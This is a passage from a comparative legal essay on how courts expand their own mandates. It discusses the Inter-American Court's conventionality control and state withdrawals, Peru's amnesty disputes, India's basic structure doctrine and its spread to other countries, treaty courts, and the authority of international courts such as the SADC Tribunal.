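- In *Cabrera García and Montiel Flores v Mexico* (2010), about two environmental activists whom soldiers had detained and mistreated, it extended the duty to judges at every level and to all bodies involved in the administration of justice.
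- In *Gelman v Uruguay* (2011), it extended the duty to every public authority.
- In its 2013 order on compliance with *Gelman*, it held that authorities in states that were not parties to a case must also take its interpretation into account.
- In a 2014 advisory opinion on migrant children, it included advisory opinions among the interpretations that authorities must consider.

The Convention does not expressly provide for any of these extensions. The last two go furthest beyond the text, because Article 68 limits the duty to comply to the parties to a case, and the article on advisory opinions says only that states may consult the Court. The binding nature of those opinions is now a standard topic of the doctrine and has its own chapter in *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Doctrine of Conventionality Control* (2026), a memorandum from the environmental policy institute IGSD.

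The phrase about judges' own powers could greatly limit the doctrine. In Uruguay, for example, only the Supreme Court can declare a statute unconstitutional. Some scholars think every judge there must still set aside laws that conflict with the Convention. Others think ordinary judges need only do what their constitution permits, such as reading a statute in line with the Convention where the statute's wording allows. Paúl (2019), in *The Emergence of a More Conventional Reading of the Conventionality Control Doctrine*, finds that the narrower view is gaining ground and considers it the only one compatible with international law. On that view, the doctrine adds little to states' existing duties.

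### Uruguay's voters and its judges

*Gelman* raised the hardest question about the doctrine, because Uruguay had kept its amnesty by democratic means. In 1976 security forces took María Claudia García, who was pregnant, from Buenos Aires to Montevideo, and she then disappeared. They gave her baby, Macarena Gelman, to the family of a Uruguayan policeman. A 1986 law, passed after the return to democracy, required judges to ask the government whether such a case fell under the amnesty, and to close it if the government said yes. Voters kept the law in a 1989 referendum. In 2009 about 48 per cent voted to annul it, just short of the required majority.

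The Court held that popular support could not make Uruguay's amnesty law compatible with the Convention, because human rights limit what a majority may decide. Critics reply that the Court treated an amnesty twice put to the voters like those that Fujimori's government and the Chilean dictatorship had granted to their own forces. A referendum does not release a state from a treaty, so the criticism fails if the Convention clearly forbids amnesties. But the Court inferred the prohibition from general wording about hearings and remedies. Uruguay joined the Convention in 1985, and its voters could hardly have known in 1989 that an amnesty would violate it.

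Uruguay's institutions were also divided. Six days before the 2009 vote, the Supreme Court had declared the main articles of the law unconstitutional in another case. After the judgment, the government revoked its earlier decisions to close cases. Parliament restored the state's power to prosecute, excluded the years since 1986 from the limitation periods, and classified the offences as crimes against humanity.

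In February 2013 the Supreme Court struck down those last two provisions. It accepted that the Inter-American Court was the ultimate interpreter of the Convention, but found no rule in Uruguayan law that made that court's rulings binding precedents. The Inter-American Court responded a month later with the compliance order, which praised the government and parliament but criticised the Supreme Court's decision as an obstacle to the investigations (Corte IDH, 2013). By then the dispute had largely shifted from what voters wanted to whether applying the new provisions to old crimes was retroactive punishment, and which court should decide that.

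### How the doctrine differs from European supremacy

Conventionality control resembles the supremacy of European law, but the institutions behind the two doctrines are very different.

| | European Union supremacy | Conventionality control |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that prevail | The treaties and a large body of legislation | The Convention and some related human rights treaties |
| Source of new rules | EU institutions that can legislate | New treaties, or new interpretations by the Court |
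| Help for a national judge in a pending case | Preliminary reference to the European Court | None; the judge works from earlier rulings |
| Effect on a conflicting law | The judge sets it aside; the European Court does not rule on its validity | The judge should not apply it; the Court has itself declared amnesties void |
| Pressure on a state that disobeys | Fines and claims for damages | Reports to the OAS General Assembly |

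European states gave common institutions the power to legislate on trade, agriculture and much else, while OAS states made no such general transfer. But the Convention applies to almost anything a state does to people in its jurisdiction, including criminal justice, nationality and elections, so the doctrine covers matters that European law long did not.

The Inter-American system has no preliminary references, so a judge in Bogotá or Lima who is unsure what the Convention requires has to decide alone, and the Court may not see the case for ten years or more. The Court also lacks the steady supply of cases that national judges sent to Luxembourg, and by the end of 2024 it had issued only a little over four hundred judgments on the merits. It guides national judges mainly by publishing its reasoning, as in Corte IDH's *Cuadernillos de Jurisprudencia de la Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos*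 (2025), a series of casebooks with a volume on conventionality control.

### Is there a legal basis?

Supporters of the doctrine argue that rights mean little if people have to wait for a distant court to enforce them. A national judge can help a prisoner this year by refusing to apply an unlawful statute. The doctrine also spares the state an international judgment, and the text gives it some support, because judicial decisions can count as "other measures" under Article 2.

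Many national constitutions provide firmer support for conventionality control. Argentina gave the Convention constitutional rank in 1994. Colombia's constitution requires judges to interpret rights in line with human rights treaties, and Mexico adopted a similar rule in 2011. In such countries, the duty to apply the Convention comes at least partly from their own constitutions. But the constitution also sets the limits of that duty, as the German and Italian constitutional courts said about European law.

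Dias-Harrison (2025), in *Conventionality control*, argues that the doctrine has no basis in the Convention's text, in *Almonacid*, or in the principle of effectiveness, and that it is an ineffective way to enforce rights. The objection about the text is sound where the Court claims to give judges powers that their constitutions withhold, or to bind states that were not parties to a case. In those respects the doctrine expands the Court's mandate. The objection is much weaker where judges can already apply treaties, because there the Court mostly tells them to use a power they have.

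Governments that object have few ways to reverse the Court collectively. An amendment to the Convention takes effect only when two thirds of the parties ratify it, and it then binds only those that did. The Convention has no procedure for the parties to issue an authoritative interpretation. Dissatisfied states can more easily elect different judges, which takes only a majority vote, or leave.

### Trinidad and Tobago, Peru and the terms of exit

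Trinidad and Tobago was the first state to leave. It denounced the Convention in May 1998, eight years before *Almonacid*, because it wanted to carry out death sentences. In 1993 the Privy Council in London, the country's highest court of appeal, had held that executing a prisoner more than five years after sentencing was likely to be inhuman. Petitions to the Commission could take up much of that time. The denunciation took effect after a year, and in the summer of 1999 the government hanged two men whose executions the Court had ordered it to postpone.

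Peru tried to leave the Court without leaving the Convention. In May 1999 the Court ordered a new trial for four Chileans whom anonymous military judges had convicted of treason. Fujimori's government refused, and in July it withdrew its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction with immediate effect. Two politically sensitive cases were pending. One was about Baruch Ivcher, a television owner who lost his Peruvian nationality after his channel reported on abuses by the intelligence service. The other was about three constitutional judges whom Congress dismissed after they ruled against a third term for Fujimori.

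In September 1999 the Court decided that it could still hear both cases. Article 62 lets a state accept jurisdiction for a limited period or for particular cases, but it contains no rule on withdrawing an acceptance, and Peru had set no time limit. Article 78 allows a state to denounce the whole Convention with a year's notice, and the Court concluded that a state could end its acceptance of jurisdiction only by doing this. It added that even if a state could withdraw its acceptance separately, the state would have to give a year's notice.

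The Convention does not say whether a state can withdraw from the Court's jurisdiction while remaining a party to the treaty, so the Court was filling a gap, but it was also deciding how states could escape its own authority. Peru had a serious argument that it could leave the Court alone. States join the Convention and accept the Court's jurisdiction in separate acts, which suggests that they can undo them separately, and states have often ended their acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. The Court replied that a human rights treaty exists to protect individuals, not to exchange benefits between states. Its ruling made leaving harder, because a government that wants to end the Court's jurisdiction must also renounce the Convention and the rights it protects.

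Peru ignored the decision until Fujimori fell from power in November 2000. The new government resumed cooperating with the Court in January 2001. The ruling kept the cases open until Peru had a government that would obey, although it did little to bring about the change of government.

Venezuela denounced the American Convention on Human Rights under Article 78 in September 2012, and the denunciation took effect a year later. President Hugo Chávez accused the Inter-American Court of bias, particularly after it ruled for a man convicted of bombing diplomatic buildings in Caracas. The conflict was also about authority over national judges. In 2008 Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal had refused to carry out the Court's judgment in favour of dismissed judges and had urged the government to denounce the Convention. Venezuela is the closest example of a state withdrawing over the Court's claims to authority,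 but its government had quarrelled with the Court over so many cases that conventionality control was probably a minor cause.

In 2020 the Court added to the terms of exit in an advisory opinion that Colombia requested. It held that a state remains bound during the year of notice and must still comply with judgments about earlier events. Both points follow closely from Article 78. The Court also called for public debate before a state denounces the Convention, although the Convention does not mention such a debate.

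### Defiance without withdrawal

The Dominican Republic's Constitutional Tribunal contested the Court's jurisdiction in another way. In 2013 the Tribunal had ruled that many people born in the country to undocumented Haitian migrants had never been citizens. In a judgment published in October 2014, the Inter-American Court found that this ruling violated the Convention and ordered the state to stop it from having legal effect. On 4 November the Tribunal declared the country's 1999 acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction unconstitutional because the president had signed it without the approval of Congress.

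The legal challenge to that acceptance dated from 2005, but the timing suggests that the nationality judgment prompted the decision. This dispute did concern the core of the doctrine, because the Court had put its reading of the Convention above a constitutional court's reading of the constitution. The government never denounced the Convention, and the Court still treats the country as bound. Under international law, a state can rarely escape a treaty by citing a defect in its own procedure, particularly after acting for fifteen years as if it had agreed.

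Argentina's Supreme Court accepted conventionality control in 2007, when it set aside pardons for crimes of the dictatorship. Ten years later it refused to obey one part of an Inter-American Court judgment. The case began when a magazine reported that President Carlos Menem had an unacknowledged son, and the Supreme Court upheld an award of damages against the magazine's publishers. In *Fontevecchia and D'Amico v Argentina* (2011), the Inter-American Court held that this violated freedom of expression and ordered Argentina to revoke the decision. In February 2017 the Supreme Court replied that the Convention did not make the Inter-American Court a further level of appeal with the power to annul final national judgments.

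That was an objection to a remedy rather than to conventionality control itself. The two courts settled the matter within a year. The Inter-American Court suggested that a note on the old judgment might be enough, and in December 2017 the Supreme Court ordered a note that the Inter-American Court had found the judgment incompatible with the Convention.

In April 2019 the governments of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Paraguay, all on the right or centre-right, sent a joint declaration to the Commission. They affirmed their support for the system but asked its institutions to respect the primary role of national authorities, leave states some discretion in how they fulfil the Convention, and order proportionate remedies that respect national constitutions. They did not propose amending the Convention, and none of them withdrew from it.

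### Where national courts accepted the doctrine

Mexico's Supreme Court accepted the doctrine in July 2011, while considering how to comply with a judgment about a man who disappeared after soldiers detained him in 1974. It held that all Mexican judges must refuse to apply laws that violate human rights treaties. Previously, only federal courts could do so, in special proceedings. In 2013 it ruled that Mexican judges must follow the Inter-American Court's case law, including from cases against other states, if it is more favourable to the individual. But it also held in the same decision that express restrictions in the Mexican constitution prevail over treaties.

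That exception became important when the Inter-American Court condemned Mexico's automatic pretrial detention in two judgments published in 2023. The constitution itself requires judges to detain people accused of certain crimes, and at the end of 2024 Mexico amended it to add more crimes to the list.

In 2017, Colombia's highest administrative court used the doctrine to annul the removal of Gustavo Petro, a former mayor of Bogotá who later became president. The Convention refers to a sentence by a criminal court as a ground for restricting political rights, but an administrative official had removed Petro and banned him from office. The Inter-American Court agreed in 2020. Colombia's Constitutional Court has been more cautious. In 2023 it let the official's office keep the power to remove elected politicians, provided an administrative judge reviews the decision.

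In 2019 Chile's Supreme Court obeyed the kind of Inter-American Court order that Argentina's had refused to follow, and declared that the convictions of eight people in cases linked to Mapuche land protests had lost their effect. Chile's training institute for judges, the Academia Judicial, now teaches conventionality control with its own textbook, *Control de convencionalidad como herramienta de protección de Derechos Humanos* (2026), written for judges' daily work.

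States comply with the Court's judgments less than this acceptance might suggest. By the Court's own figures, states had left more than 80 per cent of its judgments wholly or partly unfulfilled by the end of 2024. According to *Keiko Fujimori llega a la presidencia con la Corte IDH como adversaria* (Muñoz, 2026), Peru has lost over sixty cases, more than any other state, and the Court has closed only three of them for full compliance. These numbers make compliance look worse than it is, because a judgment usually contains several orders and stays open until the state has carried out all of them. A government may pay compensation and publish an apology within a year but never find the killers. The figures also leave out cases in which national judges apply the Court's interpretations without a judgment against their own state.

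### Peru in 2025 and 2026

Peruvian judges now face conflicting orders about amnesties and old crimes. In July 2024 the Inter-American Court ordered Peru not to adopt a bill that would stop prosecutions for crimes against humanity committed before 2002. Congress passed it in August as Law 32107.

The next bill granted amnesty to soldiers, police and members of civilian self-defence committees for acts between 1980 and 2000. On 24 July 2025 the Court's president ordered Peru to halt the bill immediately, or at least not to apply it until the full Court had examined its effects (*Corte Interamericana ordena frenar ley de amnistía*, 2025). President Dina Boluarte signed the bill into law in August. In September a judge in Lima reviewed the new law when a retired general asked for amnesty in a case about a 1990 forced disappearance (Corte Superior Nacional de Justicia Penal Especializada, *Resolución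 N° 10*, 2025).

Peru's Constitutional Tribunal let Law 32107 stand because fewer than the required five members voted to declare it unconstitutional. In a speech reported in January 2026, the Tribunal's president explained that it must uphold any law that five members do not vote to strike down, and that Peruvian procedure then forbids judges to disregard that law (Tribunal Constitucional, 2026). The Inter-American Court's doctrine requires judges to disregard the law if it violates the Convention.

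Judges who follow the Inter-American Court now risk their careers. In June 2026 United Nations experts criticised disciplinary proceedings against judges who had applied international human rights law (Crónica Viva, *Corte IDH*, 2026). A month later the Commission raised the same concern about officials who refuse to apply the amnesty or the time limits (Saavedra, *CIDH exhorta al Estado peruano a no iniciar investigaciones contra operadores*, 2026). A government can thus weaken a compliance constituency without leaving the treaty by punishing the people who make the Court's rulings effective at home.

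Law 32107 also affects cases outside the armed conflict. On 27 October 2026 a prosecutor used it to close an investigation into the forced sterilisation of 4,172 people under Alberto Fujimori's government, while acknowledging that the facts had the elements of a crime against humanity. Palomino (2026), in *La CIDH pide revertir el archivo de las esterilizaciones forzadas*, reports that the Commission has asked Peru to reverse this decision and repeal the law. In March the Court had ruled against Peru in the case of Celia Ramos, who died after a forced sterilisation.

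Fujimori's daughter Keiko became president on 28 July 2026. During the campaign she said that Peru would leave the Court if necessary, but her government programme did not propose it. In August her justice minister said that the cabinet had not discussed leaving. He wanted to negotiate with other OAS governments for a "deep reform" that included a change of officials, according to Panamericana Televisión's *Ministro Ernesto Álvarez* (2026). In La Razón's *Excanciller Miguel Ángel Rodríguez Mackay* (2026), a former foreign minister calls for Peru to denounce the Convention and create an Andean human rights court with Colombia, Ecuador and Bolivia.

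If Peru left, it would be the clearest case so far of a withdrawal connected to conventionality control, because the amnesty dispute is about whether national judges must refuse to apply a statute. Peru would remain bound for a year after giving notice, and the Court could still hear cases about violations committed before the exit took effect, so leaving would not end the dispute quickly.

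## Limits on amendment: basic structure doctrines

Peru can escape the Inter-American Court by leaving the American Convention. A parliament cannot leave its own constitution, but it can usually overturn a ruling it dislikes by amending the constitution. The review essay *On Yaniv Roznai's Theory of Substantive Unamendability* (Acar, 2017) cites several scholars who accept judges' power to annul statutes partly because amendments can overturn their rulings. Since 1967, however, courts in several countries have claimed the power to annul amendments too.

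### Written limits and inferred limits

Entrenchment protects a rule from change by the ordinary amendment procedure. Germany's constitution entrenches some rules expressly. Article 79(3), in the Constitute Project's *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*, forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into Länder, their participation in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The constitution's drafters wrote these limits, which German judges have to interpret. The Federal Constitutional Court has never annulled an amendment under this article.

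Written limits on amendment have become common. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, finds them in 17 per cent of constitutions from 1789 to 1944 and 53 per cent of those from 1989 to 2013. These limits are not always permanent. In 1989 Portugal deleted collective ownership of the means of production from its list of unamendable principles, and nobody asked a court to review the change.

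India's constitution sets no explicit limit on what can be amended, so its Supreme Court inferred one. Inferring such a limit expands a court's mandate, because the court gains a power over amendments that nobody gave it. It also makes the court much harder to correct. European governments needed unanimity to limit the *Barber* ruling on pensions, and the limit took effect once they agreed. But if judges can annul amendments on grounds they inferred themselves, even a unanimous parliament may be unable to overturn their interpretation.

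### India: from land reform to the basic structure

After independence, Indian states passed laws breaking up large estates, and landowners challenged those laws as violations of their fundamental rights. Parliament responded with amendments, including one that created the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that courts could not strike down for violating those rights. The Supreme Court upheld such amendments in 1951 and 1965.

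In *I. C. Golaknath & Ors. vs. State of Punjab & Anrs* (1967), the Supreme Court of India reversed its position, by six votes to five, on whether Article 13(2) of the constitution limits amendments. The article forbids the state to make any "law" that takes away or abridges fundamental rights. The majority held that an amendment is a law in this sense, partly because Parliament passes it in much the same way as other laws. The minority thought the article covered only ordinary legislation.

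The ruling applied only to future amendments, because the judges feared chaos if they undid years of land reform. The landowners therefore lost, and the government, like Italy's in *Costa v ENEL*, had no order to disobey. The majority left open whether Parliament could change the constitution's "fundamental structure". They also suggested that Parliament might call a constituent assembly if it needed to restrict rights.

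In 1971, India's Parliament passed an amendment stating that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution and that Article 13 did not apply to amendments. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, was already fighting the state's attempt to acquire the monastery's land and became the lead petitioner against this and other amendments. Thirteen judges heard the case over 66 days and delivered eleven separate judgments on 24 April 1973.

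According to a history of the case in The Wire, an Indian news site, six judges found implied limits on the amending power and six found none. Justice H. R. Khanna rejected implied limits, but held that the word "amendment" means that the old constitution must survive in recognisable form. His vote created a seven-to-six majority for the view that Parliament may not alter the constitution's basic structure. The Court overruled *Golaknath* and upheld the 1971 amendment, so Parliament could restrict rights again, as long as it left the basic structure intact.

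The Chief Justice, who was retiring that day, passed round a one-page summary called "View by the Majority". Nine judges signed it, including two who had written in favour of unlimited power to amend. One of them, Y. V. Chandrachud, had seen the views of only four of his twelve colleagues before he finished his own judgment. The lawyer T. R. Andhyarujina later conceded that the basic structure doctrine had been a useful check on Parliament, but argued that the eleven judgments contain no majority for it.

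Within days, Indira Gandhi's government passed over three senior judges from the majority and made one of the dissenters, A. N. Ray, Chief Justice. In 1975 the Court used the doctrine to annul an amendment that shielded Gandhi's disputed election from judicial review. A few days later, Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider the original ruling, but he dissolved the bench on the third day.

In 1976, during a state of emergency in which the government jailed opponents and censored the press, Parliament added two clauses to the article on amendment. One removed every limit on the amending power, and the other barred courts from reviewing amendments. The owners of a nationalised textile company challenged both clauses in *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. vs. Union of India & Ors* (Supreme Court of India, 1980). All five judges agreed to strike them down, as the law minister told parliament (Rajya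 Sabha, 1980). Chandrachud, by then Chief Justice, reasoned that the constitution had given Parliament a limited power, that the holder of a limited power cannot use it to remove its limits, and that the limit on amendment was therefore part of the basic structure too.

This argument made the doctrine immune to amendment. It assumes that Parliament's power was limited from the start, the point that Parliament disputed and the Court had settled by one vote. But the new clauses would have let Parliament repeal the whole constitution without review, and the emergency had given the judges good reason to take that possibility seriously.

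### Judges who choose judges

Appointing new judges can correct even a court that has the power to annul amendments. In 2015, however, the Indian Supreme Court used the basic structure doctrine to keep control of appointments as well.

Under India's constitution, the president appoints senior judges after consulting the Chief Justice. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that "consultation" gave judges the final say, and a group of its most senior members, the collegium, has chosen new judges since then. In 2014 Parliament passed an amendment to replace the collegium with a commission. No one in either house voted against it, and more than half the states ratified it. The commission had six members: the Chief Justice, two other senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". Any two of them could block a candidate.

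On 16 October 2015 the Supreme Court of India annulled the amendment by four votes to one in *Supreme Court Advocates-on-record Association And Another vs. Union Of India* (2015). The majority held that judges' primacy in appointments is part of judicial independence and so of the basic structure. SCC Online reports that the Court also put the collegium back in charge of appointments. The Attorney General had argued that the executive had the final say on appointments in fifteen other countries, including Germany, Britain and the United States. Justice A. K. Goel replied that India's constitution has its own "background and personality", and that other countries were reducing the executive's role rather than the judges' (Supreme Court of India).

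The judges had good reason to fear political appointments, given what Indira Gandhi's government did in 1973. That history justifies a strong role for judges, but it does not show that the constitution permits only the system they devised. The Court inferred its primacy in appointments from a text that mentions only consultation, then held that Parliament could not remove that primacy even by amending the constitution. None of the treaty courts has entrenched its own authority so completely.

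### The argument from delegated power

The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai has developed the most systematic defence of these doctrines. It has three steps:

1. The people make the constitution, and through it they delegate the power to amend it.
2. A delegate may not use its power to destroy the constitution that created it, or the basic principles on which that constitution rests.
3. Courts may decide what those principles are and annul amendments that destroy them.

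Roznai calls the people's power to make a constitution primary and the power to amend it secondary. On this view, whoever amends the constitution acts as the people's trustee, which fits the rule that an amendment is valid only if it follows the procedure in the constitution. But it is less clear that "the people" made the constitution. Only a minority of adults could vote for the provincial legislators who chose most of India's Constituent Assembly, whereas all adults could vote for later parliaments. Other constitutions came from coups or foreign occupiers. Acar adds that the people change with each generation, so it is doubtful whether judges can still attribute the original limits to them.

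Even if the power to amend is delegated, it may not be limited in substance. Roznai quotes the objection that delegation does not imply such limits, because an amending body could follow the procedure exactly and still replace the whole constitution. He answers that an agent is never the equal of its principal, and that a power to amend something presupposes that the thing survives. This is persuasive for an amendment that abolishes elections, but less so for one that adds a minister to an appointments commission, which most people would call a change to the constitution rather than its destruction. Roznai covers such cases by arguing that a constitution without its basic principles is no longer the same constitution, but this argument depends heavily on how many principles count as basic.

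Limits on amendment can exist without judges to enforce them, as Roznai accepts, so courts need a separate justification for writing that list. Acar doubts that every constitution has a coherent core for judges to find. The Indian conflict began over property, on which socialists and liberals in the Constituent Assembly had compromised. In 1978 Parliament removed the right to property from the fundamental rights, which suggests that it had never been part of the basic structure, even though landowners' claims had given rise to the doctrine.

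Roznai answers the charge that judges are ruling over the people by saying that the people can always make a new constitution. Acar points out that nobody can say how they would do this. Amendments have a legal procedure, but the primary power to make a constitution is by definition outside the law, so a parliament that thinks the judges have misread the people's will has no lawful way to ask the people. The constituent assembly suggested in *Golaknath* was an attempt to provide such a way. Roznai also proposes that judges should be more lenient towards amendments that voters have approved. That would help where referendums are free, but Acar warns that populist governments can abuse them, and cites the 2017 vote that gave Turkey's president far greater powers.

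### Where courts adopted the doctrine

Bangladesh's Supreme Court followed India in 1989, when it annulled an amendment that had divided the High Court among several cities. In 2011 it annulled the system of neutral caretaker governments during elections, and in November 2025 it reversed that decision and restored the system. The constitution's text could hardly have required both results. In 2011, Bangladesh's parliament also tried to list provisions that could not be amended. Under Roznai's theory, this list cannot bind later parliaments because a delegate cannot limit its successors.

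Colombia's constitution allows its Constitutional Court to review amendments only for procedural errors. In 2003 the Court decided that this included reviewing whether Congress had the power to adopt an amendment, and that Congress could reform the constitution but not replace it. The Court thus used a clause that restricted its review to justify reviewing more. In 2010 it stopped a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. Uribe was popular and had Congress's support, but he accepted the ruling and left office. In 2016 the Court also annulled a reform of how the judiciary governs itself, much as the Indian Court had done a year earlier.

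Kenya's Supreme Court rejected the basic structure doctrine in March 2022, by six votes to one. Two lower courts had used it to block a package of amendments that included creating the office of prime minister. The Supreme Court reasoned that Kenya's 2010 constitution already requires a referendum to change its most important parts, so judges did not need to add limits of their own. The amendments failed anyway, because the president had promoted them through a procedure reserved for ordinary citizens.

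Israel has no complete constitution, only a series of Basic Laws, most of which the Knesset, its parliament, can change by a simple majority. Navot and Roznai (2019) asked whether this made the Knesset omnipotent. In July 2023 the Knesset amended a Basic Law to stop courts from annulling decisions of the government and its ministers as unreasonable. On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the amendment by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the fifteen judges agreed that they could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, but no majority agreed on why. Judicial limits on amendment are easier to defend where a bare majority can quickly rewrite the constitution. But this amendment restricted the Court's own powers, so the judges were again ruling on the extent of their own authority.

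### Amendments that answered the judges

Governments that cannot overturn such a ruling can try to change the court. In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled an amendment meant to let women wear headscarves at universities. Acar names that ruling as one reason for the 2010 amendments, which changed the court's composition.

Mexico went further in 2024. In September it amended its constitution so that voters would elect all federal judges. Opponents challenged the reform, and on 31 October a second amendment barred any legal challenge to constitutional amendments. Five days later the Supreme Court considered a draft judgment that would have annulled parts of the first reform, but it fell one vote short of the eight it needed. Voters elected a new Supreme Court in June 2025, with a turnout of about 13 per cent. Only three sitting members stood, all of them close to the government, and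 all three won. The new court took office that September, and in 2026 it was up to its elected judges to decide whether the ban on challenging amendments was valid.

Pakistan's constitution has prohibited courts from questioning amendments since 1985. In 2015 most of the Supreme Court's judges nevertheless claimed the power to review amendments, though they upheld the ones being challenged. In November 2025 parliament passed the 27th Amendment, which moved constitutional cases, including any challenge to the amendment itself, to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The president appointed the new court's first judges on the prime minister's advice, and two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest.

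The new arrangement was in force but still contested a year later. In August 2026 the Supreme Court refused to accept a petition against the amendment (Express News, 2026). In November a speech by the leader of the Pakistan People's Party, which had voted for the amendment, raised new questions about the Federal Constitutional Court (FCC). Lawyers welcomed his remarks and urged the party to act on them (Malik, 2026, *Bilawal's speech raises more questions about FCC*). Eight days later the law minister defended the court as a longstanding demand of the bar associations (Malik, 2026, *Law minister defends creation of FCC*).

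The Mexican and Pakistani amendments ban judicial review of constitutional amendments, much like the clauses that the Indian Court struck down in *Minerva Mills*. Such a ban works only if sitting judges are willing to obey it, but Mexico and Pakistan also replaced the judges who might have annulled theirs.

### Do treaty courts have an equivalent?

The European Court of Justice has come closest to adopting a basic structure doctrine. In 1991 the European Community and its neighbours planned a common economic area with a new court, on which some of the European Court's judges would sit. In Opinion 1/91 the European Court held that this system of courts conflicted with "the very foundations of the Community", because it threatened the Court's exclusive power to interpret Community law. The Commission had also asked whether governments could solve the problem by amending the treaty article on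 association agreements, and the Court replied that they could not.

Some lawyers see in this answer a European basic structure that no amendment can change. On a narrower reading, which is at least as plausible, the Court meant only that changing one article would not have removed the conflict with another article, which made the Court responsible for upholding the law. The Court never had to choose between these readings, because the governments redesigned the agreement and gave the neighbouring states a separate court. The Court approved the new version in 1992.

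In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court annulled a Community regulation as it applied to Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a United Nations committee had listed as an associate of al-Qaeda. The regulation froze his assets, and he had received neither the evidence against him nor a hearing. Although the regulation carried out a binding Security Council resolution, the Court held that no international agreement could override the Community's constitutional principles. It added that even a treaty article protecting states' older obligations, such as those under the UN Charter, could not justify departing from human rights. This implies that some parts of the treaty rank above others, which is the first step in a basic structure doctrine. But the Court annulled a regulation, not a treaty amendment, and the member states remained free to change their treaty.

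The Court reviewed a treaty amendment in *Pringle* (2012), when an Irish member of parliament challenged a change that allowed a permanent rescue fund for the euro. Governments had used a simplified procedure that, under the treaty, may not increase the Union's powers. The Court checked that condition and upheld the amendment. It enforced a written limit, like Germany's, rather than one it had inferred.

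Roznai's argument also fits treaties poorly. The people make a constitution and a parliament amends it, so the parliament can be seen as the people's delegate. The states that amend a treaty are usually the ones that made it, or have since joined on equal terms. A treaty court could answer that the treaty also belongs to private persons, as the European Court of Justice suggested in *Van Gend en Loos*. But it would then need national judges to disregard an amendment that their own parliaments had ratified.

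Treaty courts have sometimes insisted that governments use the full amendment procedure. In *Defrenne* (1976) the European Court refused to let governments postpone equal pay for women by resolution, and the NAFTA tribunal in *Pope & Talbot* suggested that the ministers' note was really an amendment. The governments could have met both objections by ratifying a formal amendment, whereas in India even a formal amendment cannot change the constitution's basic structure.

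## Acceptance: courts whose expansive rulings did not win authority

Indian governments fought the basic structure doctrine but largely obeyed the judgments that applied it. Several international courts issued expansive rulings with less success. Governments ignored their rulings, took away private persons' right to sue, or let the judges' terms run out.

### What counts as authority

States that create a court give it legal competence, the formal right to decide certain disputes, but this does not guarantee that anyone will obey it. In *How Context Shapes the Authority of International Courts*, Alter, Helfer and Madsen (2016) therefore treat a court as having authority only over those who recognise a duty to comply with its rulings and take meaningful steps to put them into effect. By this definition, a court lacks authority over a minister who calls a judgment binding but does nothing,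 and over a government that does what the judgment requires only for reasons of its own.

The test does not depend on motives or require full compliance. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans on death row, because officials had violated their right to consular help. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court held that he had no power to order this. Alter, Helfer and Madsen still count his instruction as recognition of the International Court's authority.

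They distinguish five levels of authority. The last, popular authority, exists when the general public also recognises a court's rulings, but their project does not examine it. The table shows the other four:

| Level | Who recognises the rulings and acts on them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | The East African Court of Justice in trade law |
| Narrow | The parties to the case | The Caribbean Court of Justice in its first regional cases |
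| Intermediate | Officials, judges and others who may face similar cases | The Inter-American Court in Chile |
| Extensive | The wider legal world, including lawyers, campaign groups and scholars | The European Court of Justice |

A court can have a higher level of authority without having the lower ones. The International Criminal Court, for example, has extensive authority among specialists in its field but often cannot get custody of the people it charges. A court's authority can also be extensive in only one subject, as the Andean Tribunal's was in intellectual property.

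A busy docket doesn't prove that a court has authority either. A growing number of complainants suggests that people find the court useful, but some complainants want publicity rather than compliance. Human rights activists in East Africa, for example, sue partly to shame their governments. A court that announces a wider mandate gains no new control until somebody acts on the announcement.

### Southern Africa: a tribunal that lost its judges

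In 2000 the members of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a mainly economic organisation, agreed to create a tribunal modelled on the European Court of Justice. *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) reports that European donors had doubted whether the region could integrate without a credible way to settle disputes. According to a summary from the British International Studies Association, this was part of a wider pattern in which African states endorsed international institutions to pre-empt donor pressure, and some of these shallow commitments had unexpected effects.

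The Tribunal's first major case came from Michael Campbell, a white Zimbabwean whose farm covered about 1,200 hectares. A 2005 amendment to Zimbabwe's constitution had transferred listed farmland to the state, limited compensation to improvements on the land, and barred courts from hearing challenges. Campbell applied to the Tribunal in October 2007, and 77 other applicants later joined him.

Zimbabwe objected that the SADC treaty only stated principles and set no standards for judging a government's conduct. The members had adopted protocols on many subjects but none on human rights or land reform, and it argued that judges who borrowed standards from other treaties would be legislating. The SADC Tribunal's *Campbell v. Zimbabwe* (2008) rejects this in a few paragraphs:

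1. The Tribunal's own protocol tells it to develop its case law with regard to applicable treaties and general principles of international law, so it may look elsewhere when the SADC treaty is silent.
2. Article 4(c) of the treaty requires members to act in accordance with "human rights, democracy and the rule of law", and no further protocol is needed to give this effect.
3. The Tribunal therefore has jurisdiction over any dispute about these subjects.

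The argument has some support in the text, because the Tribunal could hear disputes about the treaty's application and Article 4(c) is part of the treaty. But the argument uses one line of general principles to give the Tribunal jurisdiction over almost anything a government does to its people. An expert panel had considered including human rights in the Tribunal's mandate and decided against it. Even Moyo, a legal scholar who supports the findings against Zimbabwe, calls the reasoning on jurisdiction superficial. The ruling is a fairly clear attempt by the Tribunal to expand its mandate.

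The judges found that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to courts, had discriminated by race and owed the farmers compensation, though one judge dissented on discrimination. Alter, Gathii and Helfer think that a ruling on access to courts alone would have been a mostly symbolic victory. The other findings challenged President Robert Mugabe's main domestic policy.

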